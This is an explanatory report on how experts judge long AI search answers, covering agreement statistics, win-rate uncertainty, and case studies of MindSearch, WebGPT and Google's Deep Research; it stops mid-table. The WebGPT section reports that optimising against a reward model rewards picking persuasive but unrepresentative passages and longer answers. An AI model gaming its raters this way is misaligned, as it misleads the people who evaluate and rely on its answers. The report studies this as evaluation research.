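# Expert judgements of long AI search answers: how depth, breadth and factuality are rated, and what the ratings show

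## What is judged and how the judgements are collected

An open-ended search answer is a long text that a language model (a program trained on very large amounts of writing to produce more of it) writes after searching the web, in response to a question with no single correct answer. An answer that is as long as a report, draws on many searches and cites its sources is usually called a deep research report. OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and others offer systems that write them. Developers and readers want to know whether a change has improved the answers and how far they can be trusted. Because there is no reference answer to compare them with, researchers ask experts in the field to judge them. The value of these judgements depends on what the researchers asked, whom they asked and how they counted the replies.

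### From a question to a cited answer

Suppose somebody asks whether a household should replace its gas boiler with a heat pump. A search-augmented model typically splits the request into sub-questions, such as how a heat pump works, what it costs to run and which houses suit it. For each sub-question, the model sends several queries to a search engine and gets back page titles and short summaries. It reads the pages that look most useful and drafts a partial answer. If the draft raises a new question, the model searches again. Finally, it merges the drafts into one text, with links to the pages it relied on. The model can make mistakes at any step, such as missing a sub-question, picking a bad page or misreporting a good one.

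A closed-answer benchmark, a test whose questions have a fixed correct answer, can be scored without anyone's opinion. For example, if a question asks what year a treaty came into force, a short script can compare the reply with an answer key. Nobody can write such a key for the heat pump question, because many quite different texts would be good replies. *CompareDR* (Wu, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of two reports on Japan's elderly consumer market up to 2050, both of which do what the user asked. One estimates total demand under several scenarios and examines how much the estimate depends on its assumptions, while the other divides older people into groups and discusses what each group might buy.

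Comparing each answer with a single model answer doesn't solve this problem. Huang, Yan and colleagues (2026) point out in *DRBench Pro* that a single reference rarely contains all the relevant knowledge, so a report may lose marks for true and useful material that the reference lacks. Xu, Song and colleagues (2023) tried twelve automatic text measures in *A Critical Evaluation of Evaluations for Long-form Question Answering*, and none reliably matched human judgements of overall quality. LLM judges, which are language models that score answers in place of a person, have since done much better. The evaluator that Wu and colleagues built agreed with 69 of 80 human preferences, though they had to collect those preferences to measure the agreement.

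### Depth, breadth and factuality

Depth is how thoroughly an answer explains the matters it takes up. Breadth is how many relevant aspects or viewpoints it covers; some researchers call this coverage or completeness. Factuality is whether its statements are true. Chen, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *MindSearch*, asked their experts for exactly these three judgements, and most other studies use some variant of them. Here is an invented answer to the heat pump question:

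A heat pump moves heat instead of making it. Outdoors, a refrigerant evaporates at low pressure and absorbs heat from the air. A compressor then raises the refrigerant's pressure and temperature so that it can condense indoors and release the heat. Because the electricity only has to drive this cycle, one unit of it can deliver about three units of heat. Below freezing, the outdoor air contains no heat and the pump stops working.

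The answer is fairly deep on the one topic it covers, but it is very narrow. It omits the purchase price, the cost of electricity compared with gas, insulation and noise. Its last sentence is false, because air below freezing still contains heat that heat pumps can extract.

Depth and breadth are matters of degree, and how much is enough depends on the reader. A heating engineer may find an explanation shallow where a householder finds it excessive, and neither is mistaken. The truth of most individual statements, however, doesn't depend on the rater. If the same two people disagree about whether a heat pump can run at −5 °C, one of them is wrong, and a test would show which. Raters still have to use some judgement when deciding which of two whole answers is more factual, because one grave error may matter more than three trivial ones. Open-ended answers also contain forecasts and recommendations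 whose truth nobody can check yet.

Factuality is commonly confused with citation support and with completeness. A statement can be false even if its source supports it. If the model had found the claim about freezing air on a web page and cited it, the citation would be accurate. Factuality also doesn't measure what an answer leaves out. If the example were cut to its first sentence, it would be entirely true but nearly useless. This is why Huang and colleagues treat coverage as a separate target.

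They also score breadth and depth separately. They build a tree of related topics from Wikipedia links, in which each main branch represents a direction of research, and an LLM judge decides which relations in the tree a report covers. The breadth score is an average over the branches, all weighted equally. The depth score gives more weight to the branches that the report develops furthest, and less credit for a remote item if the report skips the steps leading to it. The overall score is the geometric mean, √(breadth × depth), so a low score on either pulls it down. Of sixteen systems, Grok 4.5 ranked second on breadth but fifth on depth. This method is precise, but the tree fixes in advance what counts as relevant, which human readers disagree about.

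### Choices in collecting the judgements

Researchers first have to choose the questions, and a system that does best on one kind of question may not do best on another. *Deep Research, Shallow Evaluation* (Hwang, Naik and colleagues, 2026) lists twelve benchmarks for research reports that the benchmarks' creators checked against human scores. Two used questions from real users, six used questions that experts wrote or curated, three used synthetic questions, and one worked from extracted abstracts.

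An "expert" rater may be someone with a bachelor's degree in the field, which was the minimum for Xu and colleagues, or someone who has done research on the exact question being asked. Experts are expensive partly because reading is slow. The raters hired by Hwang and colleagues took 45 to 50 minutes to read and rank three reports, which largely explains why many studies have few raters and few questions.

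Raters can either compare two answers to the same question and say which is better (a pairwise preference) or score a single answer on a fixed scale, such as 1 to 10 (an absolute rating). Hwang and colleagues argue that comparing is easier, because raters needn't apply an exact definition of each criterion, and that it brings out small differences. But a preference doesn't show that either answer is good, since a system can win most of its comparisons just because the other system is very poor.

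Absolute ratings could supply that information only if all raters used the scale in the same way, and they don't. Riley, Deutsch and colleagues (2024), in *Finding Replicable Human Evaluations via Stable Ranking Probability*, studied professional translators who marked errors in machine translations, and concluded that one translator might call an error minor when another called it major. They recommend giving the same rater every system's output for a given input, so that a harsh rater is harsh to every system. Huang and colleagues used a 1–10 scale and averaged three experts' ratings for each report. A third option is to rank the outputs, as the annotators in *LifeSearch* (2026) did with reports from seven systems on each of 30 tasks.

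Raters can give one overall verdict or one for each criterion. In *LifeSearch* they ranked each set of reports by accuracy, completeness and formatting together, and each rater decided how much weight to give each of these. Two raters can therefore see the same strengths and faults and still prefer different answers. Wu and colleagues collected an overall preference and a separate preference on each of five criteria. Separate verdicts are more informative, though a rater impressed by an answer's depth could well judge its factuality more favourably too.

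Blinding means hiding from raters which system wrote which answer, so that reputation can't sway them. Removing the name may not be enough, because a familiar layout or citation style can reveal the system. Hwang and colleagues therefore converted all reports to one format. Their raters tended to rank reports from Elicit, an AI research assistant, lower than the automatic scoring did, and the researchers suspect that the reformatting was partly to blame.

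The order in which answers are shown may also affect which one judges prefer. When Wu and colleagues had LLM judges make 6,783 comparisons in both orders, the winner changed in 6.5% of them. People may be more or less susceptible to this effect than LLMs. Showing answers in random order stops the effect from favouring one system but doesn't remove it.

Readers need to know how a study counts ties to interpret its win rates. Suppose system A wins 40 comparisons, loses 30 and ties 30. Its win rate is 40% if ties count as non-wins, 57% if the researchers drop them, and 55% if each tie counts as half a win. *Ideation Arena* (2026), a study in which experts compared machine-written research ideas, uses the half-win rule.

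When several people judge the same item, researchers have to combine their votes. Majority voting is simple but discards information, since a 3–2 split counts the same as 5–0. With three options, five votes can also split 2–2–1, leaving no winner.

### How far raters agree

Inter-rater agreement is how often raters who judge the same item give the same verdict. Take two invented raters who each compare the same 100 pairs of answers:

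| | Rater 2: A better | Rater 2: tie | Rater 2: B better | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rater 1: A better | 30 | 10 | 10 | 50 |
| Rater 1: tie | 10 | 5 | 5 | 20 |
| Rater 1: B better | 5 | 5 | 20 | 30 |
| Total | 45 | 20 | 35 | 100 |

They agree on 30 + 5 + 20 = 55 pairs, or 55%. Some of that would happen even if neither had read a word. Rater 1 chooses A half the time and rater 2 chooses it 45% of the time, so by luck alone both would choose A in 0.50 × 0.45 = 22.5% of cases. Adding the same product for ties (4%) and for B (10.5%) gives a chance agreement of 37%. Kappa, which the statistician Jacob Cohen introduced in 1960, corrects for this:

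kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Here kappa is (0.55 − 0.37) / (1 − 0.37) = 0.29. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. Statisticians define chance agreement in more than one way, as *Measuring Agreement in Diagnostics* explains. If we assumed that guessers chose evenly among the three verdicts, chance agreement would be 33% and kappa would be 0.33. For more than two raters, researchers often use a related measure called Fleiss' kappa.

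Kappa can be very low despite high agreement when nearly all verdicts fall into one category. For one item in *The development and evaluation of the Patient-Controlled Admission Fidelity Checklist*, a medical study, eight raters reached 97% agreement with a kappa of 0.027. Almost every answer was the same, so raters who guessed, but gave each answer as often as these raters did, would have agreed about as much. It is best to have both figures, along with how often each verdict occurred.

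The tie rule also affects agreement. In the table, one rater called a tie and the other picked a winner in 30 pairs. Counting each of these pairs as half an agreement raises agreement on the same verdicts from 55% to 70%. Chance agreement rises too, from 37% to 53%, because raters who guessed would also get half credit. Kappa therefore rises only from 0.29 to 0.36.

Hwang and colleagues report a larger jump in agreement, from 55.0% to 82.9%, when they award half credit for one-sided ties. But half credit could raise the figure to at most 77.5%, even if all the remaining 45% of pairs were one-sided ties. Full credit would produce the reported figure if about 28% of pairs were one-sided ties, but that is a guess. The 55.0% figure, which counts one-sided ties as disagreements, is safer to use.

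None of these figures measures correctness. Two raters who both believe that heat pumps stop working at freezing point will agree perfectly about the example answer, and both will be wrong. Disagreement about facts, however, does show that someone is wrong. If two raters give opposite true-or-false verdicts on 20% of statements, one of them is wrong each time, so their average error rate is at least 10%. Disagreement about depth or breadth doesn't necessarily mean that either rater is wrong, because they may only have different needs.

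Language models can also agree with each other without being right. In *Historical Backtesting for Scientific Question Discovery* (2026), two human annotators labelled 90 items and agreed on 41–44% of them, a kappa of only 0.17. Five language models labelled the same items, and every pair of models agreed more closely with each other than any model did with a human. This may be because models with similar training make the same mistakes.

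### How certain a win rate is

A win rate comes from a sample of questions, and another sample would have given a somewhat different result. If a system wins a share p of n independent questions, the standard error, the typical size of that sampling error, is

standard error = √(p(1 − p) / n)

and a 95% confidence interval runs about 1.96 standard errors either side of p. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, recommends reporting the standard error next to every score. A system that wins 60 of 100 questions has a standard error of 4.9 points and an interval from 50.4% to 69.6%, which only just excludes an even contest. With 30 wins out of 50, the interval is 46% to 74% and no longer excludes it. Halving the error takes four times as many questions. (Where ties count as half a win, scores vary less and the formula gives an error that is slightly too large.)

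It is tempting to save on questions by putting more raters on each. Miller has the algebra for a model that answers each question several times, and it carries over to several raters per question. The uncertainty has two parts. One is that questions differ: on some nearly all experts would prefer system A, on others hardly any would. The other is that a single vote on a given question is partly luck. With K raters per question,

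variance of the win rate = (variance between questions + average variance of a single vote / K) / n

More raters shrink only the vote term, while more questions shrink everything. In Miller's worked case, where the chance of a win is spread evenly from 0 to 1 across questions, the two variances are 1/12 and 1/6, which gives:

| Questions | Raters per question | Judgements | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|
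| 100 | 1 | 100 | 5.0 points |
| 100 | 5 | 500 | 3.4 points |
| 100 | unlimited | unlimited | 2.9 points |
| 500 | 1 | 500 | 2.2 points |

With 100 questions, adding more raters cannot bring the error below 2.9 points. A researcher who treats five votes on each of those questions as 500 independent results will report an error of 2.2 points when the true figure is 3.4. The same mistake can occur whenever several comparisons come from one question. Wu and colleagues had two pairs of reports per question and avoided the mistake by resampling whole questions when they computed their intervals.

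Practical experience also mostly favours covering more items over judging each one more thoroughly. With a fixed budget, Riley and colleagues got more stable rankings of translation systems from one rating on each item than from two ratings on half as many items. In *Support Evaluation for the TREC 2024 RAG Track* (2025), which evaluated cited answers, judges checked only the first source cited for each sentence so that they could cover more topics. Some items still need more than one rater so that agreement can be computed.

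Whether to collect more items or more ratings per item depends on the statistic. Homan, Korn and colleagues (2024) ran simulations fitted to ratings of offensive and toxic comments in *How Many Ratings per Item are Necessary for Reliable Significance Testing?* They found that extra items help most when the result is a count of wins, while extra ratings per item help more when the result is the average size of the errors.

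The algebra also assumes that votes on different questions are independent, which is false if the same five people judge every question. A thousand questions would then give a very precise measure of those five people's taste, but little information about other experts. *Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling* (2026) finds that accounting for raters' habits across items increases the number of judgements needed for a significant result. On one dataset, with average error as the measure, the best number of raters per item rose from 40 to 100.

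## MindSearch: five experts choose between three search systems

In 2024, Chen and colleagues compared their search system, MindSearch, with two commercial products. The same five experts chose the best of three answers to each of 100 questions, and MindSearch won. Using the same few experts for every question makes a study cheaper to run. The paper appeared in 2025 at ICLR, a leading machine learning conference. All three systems are now old, so the ranking is out of date, but developers still run similar comparisons.

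MindSearch follows the usual steps of splitting a question, searching on each part and merging the answers, but it gives the language model two separate roles, planner and searcher. The planner writes Python code that places the sub-questions in a graph, with an arrow wherever one depends on the answer to another. Several searchers can then work on independent sub-questions in parallel. Chen's team say the system can process more than 300 web pages in under three minutes.

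In the expert comparison, MindSearch ran on InternLM2.5-7B, a freely downloadable model with about 7 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), which was small even in 2024. It competed against Perplexity Pro, the paid version of an AI search engine, and ChatGPT with web search, which ran on GPT-4o, then OpenAI's main model. A win for MindSearch would suggest that good planning can make up for a weaker model.

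### The experts' task

Chen and colleagues selected 100 real-world queries and collected an answer to each from all three systems. They replaced the systems' names with "model1", "model2" and "model3" and reshuffled the answers for every question, though the experts may still have identified a system by its style. Each expert picked the best answer separately for depth, breadth and factuality, and could change earlier choices. A majority of the five votes decided the result for each criterion.

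Because the experts named only a winner, their votes don't show which answer came second or how close the contest was.

The criteria had short written definitions. A deep answer is thorough and detailed, and goes into the intricacies of the question. A broad answer touches on various aspects of the question or on several related fields, and offers different perspectives or solutions. Both definitions reward extra material, and neither gives an expert a reason to prefer a shorter answer, even if the person asking had no use for the extra material.

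The definition of factuality requires an answer to be accurate, rest on reliable data, avoid errors and misleading content, and be truthful and credible. These criteria can conflict, because a citation can make a false sentence look more credible than a true one without a citation. Chen and colleagues don't mention asking the experts to look anything up, open the cited pages or mark false statements, so the factuality votes may reflect which answer seemed most trustworthy to someone relying on memory.

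Checking the answers properly would have been slow, and experts who do check still make mistakes. In a separate exercise, the researchers gave five experts ten questions to research and answer themselves. This took them 19 hours and 17 minutes in total, while MindSearch took 23 minutes. On one question timed in detail, the expert spent 47 minutes searching and reading and 74 minutes writing. If checking three answers also took 47 minutes per question, 100 questions would take each expert about 78 hours. The exercise measured only speed, and the researchers don't report comparing the experts' answers with MindSearch's.

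### The result, and two descriptions of it

In the caption to their results chart, Chen and colleagues write that MindSearch beats both products "by a large margin" on depth, breadth and factuality. But in the text they write that it "does not yield much better performance" on factuality (70%) compared with breadth (83%). They suspect that the extra search results distract the model from the original question, and they leave reducing false statements to future work. In the abstract, they claim improvements in depth and breadth but do not mention factuality.

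The caption suggests that factuality improved greatly, while the text suggests that it hardly improved. The figures most likely mean that MindSearch won the vote on 83% of questions for breadth and 70% for factuality. If so, the two accounts are compatible, because MindSearch also led on factuality, but by less than on breadth. The text gives no figure for depth.

The explanation about distraction assumes that the experts detected more errors in the MindSearch answers, but they may instead have found factuality harder to judge. Experts who can't tell which answer is most accurate will spread their votes, which lowers the leading system's share even if its answers are no less accurate than its rivals'. The lower figure for factuality does show that the experts didn't simply vote for their favourite answer on every criterion.

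### What a majority of five votes conceals

Five experts choosing among three answers can vote in 3⁵ = 243 ways. In 153 of these, one answer gets at least three votes, and the other 90 are 2–2–1 splits. If every expert picked at random, 63% of questions would still have a majority winner, so a majority is poor evidence that the experts agreed. Chen and colleagues report no agreement figure and don't explain how they counted the 2–2–1 splits.

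Majority voting also enlarges a modest preference. In a choice between two answers, suppose each of five experts independently favours A with a probability of 60%. The chance that at least three of them choose A is

10 × 0.6³ × 0.4² + 5 × 0.6⁴ × 0.4 + 0.6⁵ = 0.68

so A wins 68% of questions. At 70% per expert, A would win 84%.

The same happens with three answers, but the outcome depends on how the researchers treat questions with no majority. The table assumes that each expert picks MindSearch with the same probability on every question and otherwise picks each of the two rivals equally often.

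| Chance that one expert picks MindSearch | MindSearch wins, of all questions | No majority | MindSearch wins, of decided questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 33% | 21% | 37% | 33% |
| 50% | 50% | 29% | 71% |
| 58% | 65% | 22% | 83% |
| 61% | 70% | 19% | 87% |
| 70% | 84% | 11% | 94% |

The reported 70% on factuality could thus come from experts who each chose MindSearch about 61% of the time, or only half the time if the researchers dropped undecided questions. The 83% on breadth could correspond to about 70% of individual votes, or 58% if undecided questions were dropped. Nearly all experts would agree on some questions, however, which makes the difference between the reported percentages and the individual vote shares smaller. The raw vote counts would show the actual difference.

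When a system won a majority in this study, at least three of the five experts chose it first, so it would also have beaten either rival in a direct contest among the same experts. Its win therefore can't be the result of vote splitting, where two similar options divide their supporters and let a third win with a minority.

With 100 questions, the 95% confidence interval runs about 9 points either side of 70% and 7 points either side of 83%. Even the lower ends, 61% and 76%, are far above the third of decided questions that a system would win by luck, so MindSearch's lead is unlikely to be due to chance in the choice of questions. The 13-point difference between breadth and factuality is less certain. Both figures come from the same questions, so the margin on the difference is between 7 and 13 points, depending on how many questions MindSearch lost on both criteria. None of these margins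 accounts for the possibility that another five experts would have had different preferences.

### One question in full

Chen and colleagues print all three systems' answers to one of their questions, about Chang'e-6, the Chinese mission that brought back samples from the far side of the Moon in 2024. The user wants an analysis of the technical challenges and how the engineers overcame each one, a comparison with Apollo 11, and an assessment of China's contribution to space exploration.

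MindSearch's answer is about 820 words long, Perplexity's about 340 and ChatGPT's about 240. Only MindSearch's answer includes the comparison with Apollo 11, and an expert would have had good reason to choose it for breadth. It also has the most headings and citation marks. Perplexity's answer cites a single source repeatedly, and ChatGPT's, as printed, has no citations.

The order could well be different on factuality. In its passage on the mission's power supply, MindSearch describes a service called LunaGrid as providing continuous power on the lunar surface. The American company Astrobotic was still developing LunaGrid, which had no part in the Chinese mission. Perplexity names the relay satellite as Tianhe, which is the core module of China's space station. The other two answers have the correct name, Queqiao-2. ChatGPT's answer has no comparable mistake, so an expert who checked every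 claim might have picked it. Both false statements come with citations, so an expert who went by appearances would probably have picked MindSearch. An expert could notice the wrong satellite just by comparing the three answers, but nothing in the other two answers contradicts MindSearch's claim about LunaGrid.

The experts' votes on this question are unknown, and one example can't show that MindSearch's answers were usually longer. The researchers give no average lengths and don't mention putting the answers into a common format. If the other 99 questions resembled this one, the experts could have preferred MindSearch partly because its answers were long and had many headings. The researchers also don't name the experts' fields. Someone who knows the Chinese space programme would catch the LunaGrid error at once, but most other experts would need to look it up.

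### The tests with an answer key

Chen and colleagues also tested MindSearch on three closed-answer benchmarks, Bamboogle, Musique and HotpotQA. The questions in these benchmarks require several linked facts, such as who wrote a book and then where that person was born. The researchers tested each model using only its own knowledge, with MindSearch, and with ReAct, a simple search method in which the model alternates between reasoning and searching. The table gives the average score over seven sets of questions.

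| | GPT-4o | InternLM2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|
| No search | 53.5 | 28.9 |
| Simple search | 55.1 | 42.9 |
| MindSearch | 59.8 | 49.2 |

The planning method seems to help both models, scoring 4.7 points higher than simple search with the large model and 6.3 higher with the small one. But on the Musique questions that need four steps, GPT-4o scored lower with MindSearch (14.6) than without search (20.0).

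These results can't confirm the experts' ranking, because they compare MindSearch with other ways of using the same model, not with Perplexity Pro or ChatGPT with search. The closest comparison gives little support to the experts' choice. The small model with MindSearch, the version they preferred, scored 49.2, lower than GPT-4o with simple search (ReAct) or with no search. Both findings could still be right, because ChatGPT may not have searched the way ReAct does, and giving a short correct answer to a puzzle is different from writing a good long explanation.

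### When developers judge their own systems

Chen and colleagues built one of the three systems, chose the questions, wrote the criteria and selected the experts. These choices can favour their own system even without bad faith, because developers tend to value what they have worked on. A system that divides questions into parts should do well on questions that have several parts, like the one about Chang'e-6. The instructions for MindSearch's searcher also call for a "detailed and complete reply", which is close to the researchers' definition of depth. The commercial products had to serve many people who wanted shorter answers.

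Developers can also choose not to publish comparisons that their system didn't win. Some publish them anyway, and some reduce their own influence over the test. *WebGLM* (2023), a paper on an earlier search system, does both. The system's developers drew 200 questions at random from 272 that were on public display for WebGPT, a rival from OpenAI, which limited their freedom to pick questions that suited their own system. For each question, evaluators ranked the systems' answers and one written by a person, in shuffled order. WebGLM's answer beat the human one 43% of the time, compared with 45% for the larger version of WebGPT, 21% for Perplexity and 18% for the smaller WebGPT. The developers also removed all citation marks, which hid one clue to an answer's origin but made its claims harder to check.

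*QUEST* (Xie, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports a comparison of four systems in which its own open system, also called QUEST, came third. Four annotators ranked the systems' reports on 100 tasks, with the names hidden and the order random. The average ranks, where 1 is best, were 1.83 for OpenAI's Deep Research, 2.09 for Google's Gemini Deep Research, 2.29 for QUEST and 3.79 for the open system Tongyi DeepResearch. The annotators considered readability, insight, comprehensiveness and how well the report followed instructions, but not factuality. QUEST had beaten an earlier version of OpenAI's system on the same benchmark's automatic scoring. The human ranking used current versions because the older models were no longer available through the companies' interfaces. For the same reason, it would be hard to repeat the MindSearch comparison against the products of 2024.

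Letting raters declare a tie makes it easier to see how close a comparison was. In *DEEPRUBRIC* (2026), three evaluators with research experience judged 30 pairs of reports from the developers' model and its closest rival, without knowing which was which. On citation quality, the developers' model won 11 pairs, tied 12 and lost 7. Without the ties, readers would have seen only a win rate of 61%. The developers describe their model as preferred, but a split at least as uneven as 11 to 7 would occur about half the time if the two models were equally good.

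Companies sometimes disclose much less about such comparisons when they announce a product. Google's 2025 announcement, *Deep Research is now available on Gemini 2.5 Pro Experimental*, reports only that raters preferred Google's reports to those of "other leading deep research providers" by more than two to one. Li's *Deep Research powered by Gemini 2.5 Pro (experimental) now available*, on the news site 9to5Google, adds that Google's system beat OpenAI's Deep Research by 69.9% to 30.1%. The criteria were instruction following, comprehensiveness (breadth), completeness (depth) and writing quality, and did not include factual accuracy.

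The two percentages add up to 100, so either raters could not choose a tie or Google dropped or divided the ties. Google did not say how many questions it used. The 95% interval would run from 61% to 79% with 100 questions, and from 67% to 73% with 1,000. Either would support a real preference among those raters, but Google also did not disclose who they were, how many took part, whether they knew which system wrote which report, or how often they agreed.

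Google researchers reported similar win rates over OpenAI's system in *Deep Researcher with Test-Time Diffusion* (2025), 69.1% on one set of questions and 74.5% on another. But the judge was one of Google's own models, Gemini 1.5 Pro, which the researchers picked from three Gemini models after checking them against human raters. It agreed with the humans 60.8% of the time, while two humans agreed with each other 69.0% of the time. Google's system also used automatic ratings of helpfulness and comprehensiveness to improve its intermediate answers, and the judge compared final reports on the same two qualities. The win rates may therefore partly reflect how well the system had adapted to this kind of judge.

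For a later version, Google relied on tests with an answer key. Google's *Build with Gemini Deep Research* (December 2025) cites leading scores on two of them, including Google's own DeepSearchQA. An answer key removes the raters' taste from the result, but the developer still decides how to run the rival systems. *Deep Research Max* (Haas and Tadepalli, 2026) announced Google's next research agents in April. According to The Decoder's *Google launches Deep Research and Deep Research Max agents*, the rival models' scores probably depended on whether testers called the models directly or through their makers' own tools, and Google's presentation was not transparent.

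Tests by outsiders avoid some of these problems. *A guide for LLM-assisted web research*, posted on the forum LessWrong in 2025, describes a test on questions with worked-out answers. It places OpenAI's and Google's Deep Research in the same tier, a much closer result than Google's two-to-one margin. However, the testers looked for correct results while Google's raters gave preferences, and the versions may have differed. The testers also found that both systems' long reports looked impressive at first but could be hard to parse.

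Comparing many systems at once is more informative but requires many more judgements. Wu and colleagues collected 360 reports from nine systems, giving 1,440 possible pairs of reports on the same task. People judged 80 of these pairs, or about two for each pairing of systems. That is too few to rank the nine systems by human preference, and the researchers instead used the votes to test automatic judges.

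## WebGPT and the domain experts: references, blinding and expertise

The MindSearch experts apparently judged factuality without checking anything. OpenAI had tried to avoid this problem in 2021 with WebGPT, a version of its language model GPT-3 that searched the web and had to show the passages behind its answers, so that raters could compare each claim with a passage instead of relying on memory. Two years later, Xu and colleagues instead hired experts who could judge answers from their own knowledge, and compared their reasons with those WebGPT's raters had given. The models in both studies are obsolete, but researchers still have to decide whether to ask raters if a claim has a source or if it is true.

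### How WebGPT's raters compared answers

In *WebGPT*, Nakano, Hilton and colleagues (2021) gave GPT-3 a text-only browser that let it search with Bing, open links and copy passages. It then wrote an answer based on those passages and listed them as references. Nearly all the questions came from ELI5, a dataset drawn from the Reddit forum "Explain Like I'm Five", where people ask for simple explanations. The answers averaged about 140 words, far shorter than a deep research report.

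The raters were freelancers, most of them with a university degree. They compared two answers to the same question in seven steps:

1. Read the question, and flag it if it makes no sense or nobody should answer it.
2. Read the first answer and its references.
3. Rate how trustworthy those references are.
4. Mark how well supported each claim is and how relevant it is to the question.
5. Do the same for the second answer.
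6. Compare the two answers on unsupported and irrelevant information, on the usefulness of the information at each level of support, and on coherence.
7. Say which answer is more useful overall, on a five-point scale with a tie in the middle.

A claim counted as "supported" if a reliable reference backed it or if it was common knowledge. In the final verdict, raters were to give most weight to unsupported information, then to whether the answer dealt with the core question, and then to additional helpful information, the criterion closest to breadth.

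For most of the project, raters had to complete the full procedure in only 10% of comparisons. In the rest, they only had to give the final verdict. Most WebGPT preferences may therefore be overall impressions from people who knew the procedure, with no record of which claims they had checked. A comparison took about ten minutes on average.

To measure agreement, the researchers gave all raters the same set of about 100 comparisons. Two raters agreed 73% of the time, with half credit when only one of them called a tie. This is well above chance, but less impressive than it looks because raters would often agree by guessing. Xu and colleagues later analysed 17,598 comparisons between WebGPT answers, and 26% of the verdicts were ties. If the raters called ties as often on the shared set, and otherwise chose either answer equally often, guessing would have produced 53% agreement, and the kappa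 (agreement corrected for chance) would be about 0.42. The five busiest contractors supplied about half of the project's data, so the verdicts may largely reflect the taste of a few people.

### Support instead of truth

Nakano and colleagues didn't require these raters to check whether claims were true, because they expected this to be difficult and subjective. Someone who knows no chemistry can't easily check a statement about molecular bonds, but can see whether the passage beside it supports it. It is also easier to write unambiguous instructions for judging support, which makes raters agree more often. The researchers needed consistent votes because they used them to train the model as well as to evaluate it.

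*Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions* (2024) points out a drawback of this method, which is that a false claim can pass if its source contains the same error. Rating the references for trustworthiness helps only if the raters can recognise a bad source. The exception for common knowledge can also let false claims through, since some widely held beliefs are false.

The model also chose which passages the raters saw, so a rater who read only those passages couldn't see the evidence it left out. Nakano and colleagues warn that this rewards a model for selecting passages that raters will find convincing, even if they misrepresent the evidence as a whole. A small test with 60 questions about conspiracy theories and misconceptions showed early signs of a related problem. WebGPT tended to be inaccurate more often when a question took the false belief for granted, such as one about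 why the government had faked the moon landing.

The researchers tested truth separately with TruthfulQA, a set of short questions that some people would get wrong because of a misconception. Human raters judged 75% of the best WebGPT model's answers true, and 54% both true and informative. The other 21% were true but uninformative, such as "I have no comment". A quarter of the answers were false, even though the model could look things up. When asked whether someone who dreams of doing something and makes a wish will succeed, it replied that the power of thought can make a wish come true. A rater who trusted the source of this claim would have marked it as supported.

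TruthfulQA doesn't show how often WebGPT's ordinary answers were false, because its questions are meant to mislead and the researchers cut the answers to about 40 words. The researchers didn't directly measure invented facts in the ELI5 answers because raters had trouble spotting subtle ones. Raters could say which of two ELI5 answers was more factual, meaning better supported. Xu and colleagues counted 590 such ratings of WebGPT against human answers, and 75% were ties. Nakano and colleagues concluded that the model was about as accurate as the humans, but raters who couldn't tell the difference would also have called many ties.

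Newer systems also cite pages that don't support their claims. *Cited but Not Verified* (2026) tested 14 models and found that more than 94% of the links worked for 12 of them. The pages were usually on the right topic, but the score for whether they supported the specific claims ranged from 24% to 77%. According to the survey *Autonomous Research Agents* (2026), nobody yet has a reliable way to automate this check on a large scale.

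### Two opponents

Nakano and colleagues compared answers from WebGPT's best model with answers by contractors they call demonstrators, who used the same browser as the model, and with the highest-voted answers on Reddit. Ties counted as half a win in both comparisons.

| | Against demonstrators | Against Reddit answers |
|---|---|---|
| References | Shown for both answers | Removed from WebGPT's answers |
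| Instructions | The detailed seven-step procedure | A short text with three criteria |
| Raters | Familiar with the detailed instructions | New contractors |
| How to check accuracy | Compare claims with the references | Use a search engine |
| WebGPT preferred | 56% | 69% |

The second comparison was meant to be closer to ordinary use, since people who ask questions on Reddit wouldn't judge the answers in seven steps. The researchers removed the references because Reddit answers rarely have any, and a list of sources would have shown which answer came from the model. The new raters judged accuracy, coherence and overall usefulness.

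The researchers nevertheless trust the 56% preference over demonstrators more than the 69% preference over Reddit answers. Removing the references didn't hide WebGPT's style, which differed from that of Reddit users but was close to that of the demonstrators. Some Reddit answers also contained links that raters weren't allowed to open, which may have counted against those answers. Without references, raters found facts harder to check, and the brief instructions made it less clear what their preferences meant. Reddit users may also have wanted original, simplified explanations, which the researchers weren't trying to measure, and many Reddit questions had attracted only a few careless answers.

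Style alone can be a strong clue to an answer's origin. In *People who frequently use ChatGPT for writing tasks are accurate and robust detectors of AI-generated text* (2025), five people who often used language models for writing recognised 92.7% of machine-written articles and mistook only 3.3% of human-written ones for machine writing. Four people with little such experience did hardly better than chance. WebGPT's raters worked before ChatGPT existed and may not have known what machine writing looked like, but they could still have noticed that one answer didn't read like a Reddit answer.

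If raters could tell which answers came from a machine, it is hard to say which way this would bias the result. *Machine interpreting competitiveness* (2026), a comparison of human and machine interpreters, concedes that experienced raters could probably identify some of the machine output. If they judged that output more strictly, the machines' scores would be too low. WebGPT's raters might equally have preferred an answer because it sounded more formal than a Reddit post.

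The better-blinded result is also statistically weak. Xu and colleagues found 761 comparisons of 254 demonstrator answers with answers from three versions of WebGPT. The 56% for the best version therefore probably comes from about 254 questions. That gives a 95% confidence interval of roughly 50% to 62%, so the model may have been only as good as the demonstrators.

WebGPT also had an advantage over the demonstrators. The researchers had trained a second model, called a reward model, to predict the raters' preferences. WebGPT wrote 64 answers to each question and submitted the one that the reward model ranked highest. The demonstrators had similar instructions to the raters, but they couldn't use a reward model to choose among 64 drafts. A win under these conditions shows that WebGPT was good at satisfying this rating procedure, and raters with other priorities might have disagreed.

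Selecting answers in this way can also exaggerate the raters' habits. The WebGPT raters chose the longer of two answers only 57% of the time, leaving out ties. *A Long Way to Go* (2023) trained a reward model on their preferences and found that its scores rose strongly with length. When the researchers trained a language model to score higher on this reward model, most of the improvement came from longer answers.

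### What the experts noticed

Nakano and colleagues acknowledged that checking facts often takes expertise, even with a search engine. Xu and colleagues tried out 35 candidates and hired 13 experts in seven fields. For each question, the experts chose the better of two answers, with no ties allowed, and wrote a paragraph explaining why. They said this took 15 to 30 minutes. The researchers collected 260 judgements on 140 pairs of answers, at a total cost of $845.

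In 65 of the pairs, Reddit users had written both answers. In the other 75, the experts compared a popular Reddit answer with one from a version of GPT-3 that had no web search. All the questions were asked after the model's training data ended, so it couldn't have memorised the replies. The table shows how often experts preferred the model's answer and their agreement (kappa) on both kinds of pair.

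| Field | Experts | Model preferred | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|
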